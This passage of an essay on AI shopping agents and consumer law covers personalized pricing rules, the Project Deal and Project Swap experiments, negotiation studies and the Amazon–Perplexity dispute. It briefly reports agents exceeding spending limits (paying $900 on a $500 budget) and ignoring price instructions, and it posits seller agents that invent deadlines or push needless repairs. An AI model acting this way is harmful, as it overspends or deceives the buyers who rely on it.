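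The proposal's ban on personalized pricing is much narrower. It would apply only where the price is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to collect more data to find out. But the proposal's definition of vulnerability includes a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgment, and people tell sales agents about such misfortunes. If a customer had just told an airline's agent about a grandmother's death, the airline would find it hard to deny knowing that the customer was vulnerable.

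None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents and personalized prices among the subjects on which the proposal still needs careful study.

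The table gives a rough reading of how these rules would treat three things that a garage's agent might do.

| Rule | Charges more because the driver needs her car tomorrow | Invents a deadline | Sells discs it knows she doesn't need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland's pricing law | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York's One Fair Price Act, if signed | Probably banned | Not covered | Not covered |
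| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Uncertain | Banned | Banned, if the FTC can prove it |
| EU's 2005 directive | Usually allowed | Banned | Banned, if a regulator can prove it |
| EU's AI Act | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Banned only for minors and vulnerable customers | Banned | Banned, if a regulator can prove it |

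### Discounts, definitions and proof

Opponents of pricing bans object that the bans take away discounts like Cara's. Lawmakers have responded with exceptions, but an exception that lets the shop calculate Cara's discount individually also lets it overcharge Ana by giving her a smaller one.

A better rule would allow any discount that the shop publishes and gives to everyone who qualifies, such as a student price. In the one-shop example, a discount for Cara alone left buyers better off than any other arrangement. The rule wouldn't save every discount, because some people who can't afford the full price don't belong to a group that a shop can easily name.

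Vague definitions are another problem. A garage that pays a mechanic overtime to finish a repair the same day has higher costs, and charging extra to cover them isn't exploitation. The law can allow such a surcharge if it reflects the cost or applies to anyone who wants same-day service. Manipulation is harder to define, because an agent that tells a mother her worn brakes could endanger her children may be giving her a fair warning. If the law is too vague, a small garage without a lawyer might tell its agent to leave such warnings out.

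The European approach combines a general ban with a list of forbidden practices, so companies can be sure that a fake deadline is illegal, and regulators can still pursue a trick that nobody thought to list. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission add deceptive designs to the list without a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome that power but want it to cover the whole list, including offline practices.

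Proving misconduct is the most difficult problem. A customer normally sees only her own price, and nobody shows her that the brake disc a mechanic replaced was still good. Regulators can catch some personalized pricing by sending the same agent thousands of inquiries that differ in a single remark, such as "I need the car tomorrow". Needless repairs are harder to catch this way, because someone has to inspect a real car.

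Courts can also hold it against a seller when the seller has evidence and doesn't produce it. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada knew what the bereavement fare would have been but offered no evidence of it. Rivers assumed that the missing evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight. A court could do the same to a garage that couldn't produce its agent's chat logs and the mechanic's measurements. That would sometimes punish an honest garage with poor records, but a mechanic can photograph a worn disc next to a gauge in less than a minute.

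## Buyer-side agents

A repair shop is liable for a needless repair only if someone later proves it was needless. An agent working for the driver can question the repair before she pays for it. In the best experiment so far, people with a stronger agent got clearly better prices, and people with a weaker one didn't seem to notice the difference. Sellers can adapt to these agents by complicating their prices or by refusing to deal with them.

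### What an agent can do for a buyer

Suppose the driver knows that her car needs new pads and discs, and that garages' prices for the job range evenly from $400 to $520. If she asks *n* garages, the lowest quote will average

400 + 120 / (*n* + 1)

dollars. One quote averages $460, and the lower of two averages $440. If each quote takes $25 worth of her time, the second isn't worth getting. An agent that can ask for almost nothing might collect five, and the lowest of those would average $420. Asking eleven garages would save only another $10, so she doesn't need an agent that contacts everyone in the state.

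An agent can help even if she stays with the first garage. She was willing to pay $510 there, $60 more than a rival charged, to avoid losing a morning. If her agent books a slot with the rival and arranges for it to collect the car, avoiding the remaining trouble might be worth only $10 to her. The most she would pay the first garage then falls to $460, whatever it knows about her children or her budget.

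The agent can also bargain without mentioning either of them, but that may not keep her budget secret. In Alavi and Nozari's simulation, the way a buyer shopped revealed much of what the seller wanted to know.

A buyer's agent is weakest at checking the garage's diagnosis. It can ask for the brake discs' thickness, compare it with the carmaker's limit and request a photograph. But it can't measure the discs itself, so a garage that invents a measurement may fool the agent as easily as it fools the driver.

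Buying a new car avoids this difficulty, because the same model with the same options is identical at every dealer. CarEdge, an American car-buying service, offers an AI agent that contacts dealers and negotiates for the customer. It is hard to tell how much such a service saves. The gap between a car's sticker price and its final price overstates the saving, since people who haggle for themselves get discounts too. A fair test would randomly assign some customers to the agent and others to bargain alone, and count the agent's fee as part of the price.

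### Sixty-nine employees and their belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a narrower test of how much a strong agent is worth compared with a weak one. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and what prices they had in mind. Each had $100 to spend. Claude agents then listed the items on the company's messaging system and negotiated deals. No human could step in once trading had started. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls, which the employees then exchanged in person.

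Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people, but only one run counted. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The buyer's saving was about 12% of the average price, which was about $20. Employees with Opus also completed two more deals each. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38 in one run, and an Opus agent sold it to the same person for $65 in another.

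The agents chose whom to trade with, so part of the price difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than bargaining better. Anthropic notes that the figures might overstate the effect for this reason. For a buyer, though, an agent that finds a cheaper seller is as useful as one that talks a seller down.

Employees hardly seemed to notice which model they had. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce.

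This part of the evidence is weaker than the price data. The employees judged lists of deals, most of which would never happen. Someone who gets a book she wants may also not care about $2.45. The fairness scale had "unfair to one party" at one end and "unfair to the other" at the opposite end, so ratings of deals that were bad for buyers and deals that were bad for sellers could have canceled out in the average. Still, real buyers would have even less chance of noticing a weak agent, because nobody would show them the results of a better one.

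The setting was also friendlier than most markets, since the traders were colleagues who had volunteered and nobody was running a business. No one bargained without an agent, so the experiment can't show whether even the Opus users did better than they would have alone. But 46% said they would pay for such a service, which suggests many valued the time it saved or enjoyed the results.

### What agents don't know about their users

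One agent in Project Deal bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The interviews with users had lasted less than ten minutes, and the agents couldn't ask them questions afterward.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) uses a book-trading experiment to test how well agents learn their users' preferences. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books themselves, and Anthropic compared these rankings with their agents'. The agents put two books in the same order as their users 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is a poor basis for spending someone's money.

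Once trading began, the agents did well with what they knew. The market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their users, so longer conversations with users would have helped more than better bargaining. How far this applies elsewhere depends on the product. The driver's agent needs to know a lot about her brake discs but little about her tastes, while an agent choosing a mattress needs to know how its user sleeps.

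An agent could learn more from its user's emails and past purchases, but it would then have more private information to reveal if someone tricked it.

An agent's poor knowledge of its user also affects whether it should buy products or only suggest them. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, the source of the example in which a misleading shortlist put buyers off the best mattress, also models an agent that buys without showing a shortlist. This agent picks the mattress with the best balance of quality and price, so the mattresses shown beside it no longer affect the choice. Sellers' prices also stop depending on how easily shoppers get distracted. But the model assumes that the agent knows exactly what each product is worth to its user. If the agent correctly judges which product she prefers in only 61% of pairs, she may be better off choosing from a shortlist, even if it distracts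 her.

### Strong agents, weak agents and broken budgets

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) was an early warning about unequal agents. Nine models, now old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to o3, bargained over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer had a budget it was not supposed to exceed.

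The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best buyer's average discount was only 2.6 percentage points larger than the worst buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, its average discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller's model. If this pattern is general, a better agent would be worth far more to a shop than to its customers. In Project Deal, however, the stronger model's advantage was almost the same for buyers as for sellers, which gives some reason to doubt that the pattern is general.

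Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* estimates that using a weaker agent costs a buyer around 2% of the price in these simulations. It also describes a buyer's agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, although it had only $500 to spend.

A spending limit built into the payment system would have stopped that purchase even though the model did not follow its instructions. Better models also make fewer such mistakes, as Liang and Xu's more recent negotiations over supply contracts showed.

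Zhu and colleagues found that agents with generous budgets settled sooner, although they were told to get the lowest possible price. This problem is less noticeable and might be harder to fix. The driver might therefore do better to tell her agent that she can pay $430, even though her limit is $510, and have it check with her before going higher. She would lose a little time if no garage accepted $430, but her agent couldn't spend the other $80 without asking her.

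#### Friendly or firm

Buyers may also wonder how their agents should behave. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents then bargained 180,098 times over matters such as the price of a used chair, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth (such as friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (such as firmly pursuing one's own interests).

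Warm agents thanked the other side more and asked more questions. They did better overall because they reached more deals, not because they got better terms. In the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their negotiations broke down more often.

The right approach for the driver depends on what happens if the negotiation fails. If five other garages could do the repair this week, her agent can be firm. If she needs the car tomorrow and only one garage has a free slot, failing to reach a deal would be worse for her than paying a slightly higher price.

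Participants in the competition chose how warm to make their agents, so the warm instructions may also have been better written in other ways. Telling an agent to be aggressive made no detectable difference in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. That experiment had fewer than 800 deals across its four runs, which may be too few to detect a modest effect. In both of Anthropic's experiments, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions, so clever instructions may not make up for a cheap agent.

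### Sellers who complicate their prices

An agent that chooses well among today's offers may do worse once sellers have adapted to it. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, explores this with two invented companies that sell subscriptions. Over a contract of *T* months, a customer pays

*s* + *T*[*b* + *m* + *r* × max(*u* − *f*, 0) − *d*]

Here *s* is a setup charge, *b* the basic monthly fee and *m* the company's markup. The buyer also pays a rate *r* for any usage *u* above a free allowance *f*, and gets a credit *d* if her usage is high enough. Each company chose one of three markups and one of three ways to describe the contract. All three descriptions were complete and truthful, but the most complicated one used annual amounts and charges per 100 units, which the buyer had to convert.

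A language model then chose one of the two contracts or neither. On a fixed set of offers, it made the best choice 84% of the time with a calculator, but only 69% of the time when it was given the correct total cost of each contract instead.

Ning next worked out what the companies would do if each knew how the agent responded and wanted to maximize its profit. More than one outcome was possible, so Ning compared the worst ones for the buyer, who gained 53 units of surplus with the disclosed totals and 33 with the calculator.

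A made-up example shows how a more accurate agent can lead to worse offers. Two shops sell the same contract for $100, and it costs each shop $95 to provide. They split the buyers evenly, so each earns $2.50 per buyer in the market. One shop considers adding a $40 fee in a complicated clause. Suppose buyers use an agent that misses the fee 16% of the time and is otherwise perfect. Half of the buyers whose agents miss it, or 8% of all buyers, will choose the shop with the fee. That shop earns $45 from each of them, or $3.60 per buyer in the market, so adding the fee raises its profit.

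Now suppose buyers use an agent that picks the wrong contract 31% of the time when two prices differ by a dollar, but always notices a $40 fee. The fee would drive away every customer, so neither shop adds it. The second agent makes more mistakes, but each one costs the buyer only a dollar. Something like this may explain Ning's result, although Ning doesn't claim to have established the cause.

The ranking of the two aids is also uncertain. Ning calculated the companies' choices on 32 invented situations and applied them to 16 new ones. Disclosure beat the calculator by about 26 units, with a margin of error that excluded zero. But when Ning recalculated the companies' choices on resampled data, the results ranged from a 13-unit lead for the calculator to a 34-unit lead for disclosure. The totals in the experiment were also correct by design, whereas in a real market someone would have to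 check them.

The experiment is more convincing as a criticism of how people test shopping agents. A test that counts correct choices treats a $1 mistake and a $40 mistake alike, and it can't show which prices the agent will encourage sellers to charge. Sellers still have to find an agent's weaknesses before exploiting them. Finding them would be much easier if millions of buyers used the same agent, because a seller could get a copy and test thousands of price lists on it.

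### When a pricing agent meets a buying agent

Even if both sides want a fair deal, their agents may fail to agree on one. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller and a buyer who each give an agent a rule in advance. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of what the product is worth to her. The buyer tells her agent to insist on a share σ. Neither agent knows the true value. If the seller's agent estimates it at *m*<sub>S</sub> and the buyer's agent at *m*<sub>B</sub>, they can trade only if

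(1 − η)*m*<sub>S</sub> ≤ (1 − σ)*m*<sub>B</sub>

Suppose the garage and the driver both think she should keep 20% of the repair's value to her. The garage's agent estimates that value at $600 and asks for $480. Her agent estimates it at $550 and won't pay more than $440. They fail to agree, although they follow the same rule and the repair would cost the garage only $350.

Evidence can sometimes fix this. The garage's estimate may be higher because its mechanic has measured the brake discs. If the garage can prove the discs are thinner than the carmaker's limit, the buyer's agent may raise its own estimate to $600 and accept the price.

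The garage could instead prove that its pricing program follows the 20% rule. This would reassure her that it hadn't added $50 because she needs the car tomorrow, but her agent would still value the repair at $550 and refuse. Neither kind of proof helps much if the two sides' rules conflict. A garage that leaves its customers 10% can't sell to an agent that demands 20% unless the agent values the repair at least 12.5% more than the garage does. No such proof can establish what the repair is worth or whether 20% is a fair share.

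Where proof works, it can make both sides less defensive. In one of Xie's examples, a product is worth either 1 or 3 units to the buyer. Without proof, the seller sometimes charges a high price that only the keenest buyers accept, and the buyer protects herself by demanding at least 25% of the value. If the seller can prove that it always charges the lower price, it earns goodwill by doing so, the buyer needs to demand only 5%, and every buyer gets the product.

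In this example, the seller's payoff, including goodwill, rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before subtracting the cost of the proof. By the same numbers, the buyer's average surplus also rises, from about 0.47 to 0.56. She accepts a smaller minimum share but no longer misses worthwhile purchases.

Sellers won't necessarily provide the right amount or kind of proof, though. The garage may provide too little because it has to pay for the proof, while part of the benefit goes to drivers who no longer need to check. It may also provide too much proof that only helps it charge more, such as evidence that a customer values a repair highly.

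In Xie's model, an excessive offer damages the seller's relationship with the buyer even if the buyer's agent rejects it, because the agent keeps a record. Sellers who want repeat business may therefore avoid such offers, unless they can easily return under another name. The model is theoretical and uses no data from real markets. It also assumes that agents follow their rules exactly, which language models often don't.

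### Sellers who refuse to deal with agents

A seller that doesn't want to bargain with an agent can try to keep it out. The main legal test of this involves Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its users. *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026) dates the start of their public dispute to November 2025. A lower court temporarily barred the agent from buying on Amazon while the lawsuit continued.

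On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that ban. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. In their view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

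Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. That goes rather far for a decision about a temporary ban. Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) notes that the lawsuit was still under way after the August ruling. Retailers have some fair reasons to be careful about software that can log into customers' accounts and spend their money. They also have less admirable ones, since an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product skips advertisements and makes no impulse purchases.

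Winning in court wouldn't guarantee useful access either. A retailer could redesign its pages so often that agents keep failing, or offer its best discounts only in its own app. A garage could ask the driver to phone. Senator Warner's bill wouldn't help her there, because it covers only very large platforms.

Common technical standards might make sellers more willing to cooperate. The Agent2Agent protocol is meant to let agents from different makers communicate. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which Xie uses as an example, keeps signed records of the user's authorization and the cart's contents, separate from the payment. A shop could use these records to check that a real customer had approved a purchase. The owner of the agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone could use them to show that she had approved only $500.

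Such records don't prove that a price is fair or that an agent searched honestly. Standards can also give sellers more control, since a shop that accepts only agents on an approved list can exclude the ones that bargain hardest.

### Agents that sellers pay for

The easiest way to give everyone an agent is to make it free and charge the sellers. Suppose a free agent collects 3% from whichever garage gets the job. It earns $14.40 from a $480 repair and $12.60 from a $420 one, so its maker gains only $1.80 by sending the driver to the more expensive garage. But the agent earns nothing if it tells her that her old discs are fine, or if it sends her to a cheaper garage that refuses to pay the fee. A seller-funded agent might compare the garages on its list quite well and still judge poorly whether she needs a repair at all.

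Paying the agent's maker a share of the savings gives the maker an incentive to exaggerate what the buyer would have paid without the agent. Suppose the maker gets 20% of the savings, and the buyer pays $420 for a repair that would otherwise have cost $480. The maker earns $12, but it would earn $36 if the agent convinced the buyer that the repair would have cost $600.

Although the buyer has to pay it herself, a flat fee avoids both problems, because the agent's maker earns the same whether she repairs the car, waits or goes elsewhere. A duty of loyalty could restrain the other arrangements, but regulators would have less to watch under a flat fee.

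### Buyers without a good agent

Anthropic asks whether differences between agents will reinforce existing economic inequality, and Zhu and colleagues raise the same concern. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also says that an economy of AI agents could make inequality worse.

Subscription fees are probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of running an agent. A conversation with Javo cost its seller only 6 cents, but a $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year. If an agent saved its user 12%, the difference between the strong and weak buyers' agents in Project Deal, she would have to spend $2,000 a year on negotiable purchases to cover the fee. Someone with little money may make one large purchase in a year and spend the rest on groceries at fixed prices. She would do better to pay a dollar or two for an agent when she needs one, such as when her car breaks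 down.

Other people won't use an agent even if it's free. Half of US adults weren't using chatbots in early 2026. Whether people without agents gain or lose from other people's agents depends largely on how sellers set prices. If a garage charges everyone the same posted price, customers whose agents compare quotes keep that price down for everyone else. If it quotes privately, it can offer $420 to agents and $480 to people who write for themselves. As more of the careful shoppers get agents, a message from a human becomes a better sign that the customer won't look elsewhere.

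#### Extending the protection

One remedy would be to require garages to post prices for standard jobs, or to offer everyone the price they give agents for the same work. A driver without an agent would then benefit from her neighbors' agents. Garages might respond by raising the price they offer agents, so the rule would work best where garages face a lot of competition.

Poorer buyers may not need the best model if the task is simple enough. In *Faithful Delegates?*, a program with fixed rules served its users more reliably than the language models. A public library or consumer organization could offer a similar program for car repairs. It would request the disc measurement, collect quotes and reject any price above the driver's limit.

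The program should avoid haggling, because a weaker agent is likely to lose. It could instead ask five garages for sealed quotes and take the lowest. The price would then depend mainly on competition between the garages, and hardly at all on the skill of the driver's agent. Tomašev and colleagues consider auctions for a related purpose, sharing resources fairly among agents. Neither an auction nor a brilliant negotiator would do much for a driver in a town with one garage, because the driver would have no alternative.

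Buyers also need independent tests, because people may never realize that their agents are weak. Testers could have each agent make the same purchases and publish what it paid, how often it exceeded its budget and how often it bought something unnecessary. A single accuracy score would hide the expensive mistakes. Each test should use new price lists, including complicated ones that sellers have designed to exploit agents.

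A sealed-bid program would still need a correct description of the job. If five garages competed to replace discs that were still in good condition, the driver would get a good price for work she doesn't need. A public program could therefore pay for a mechanic to measure the discs first, using one who won't do the repair. A $20 visit would cost much less than the $280 she might otherwise spend on replacing them.
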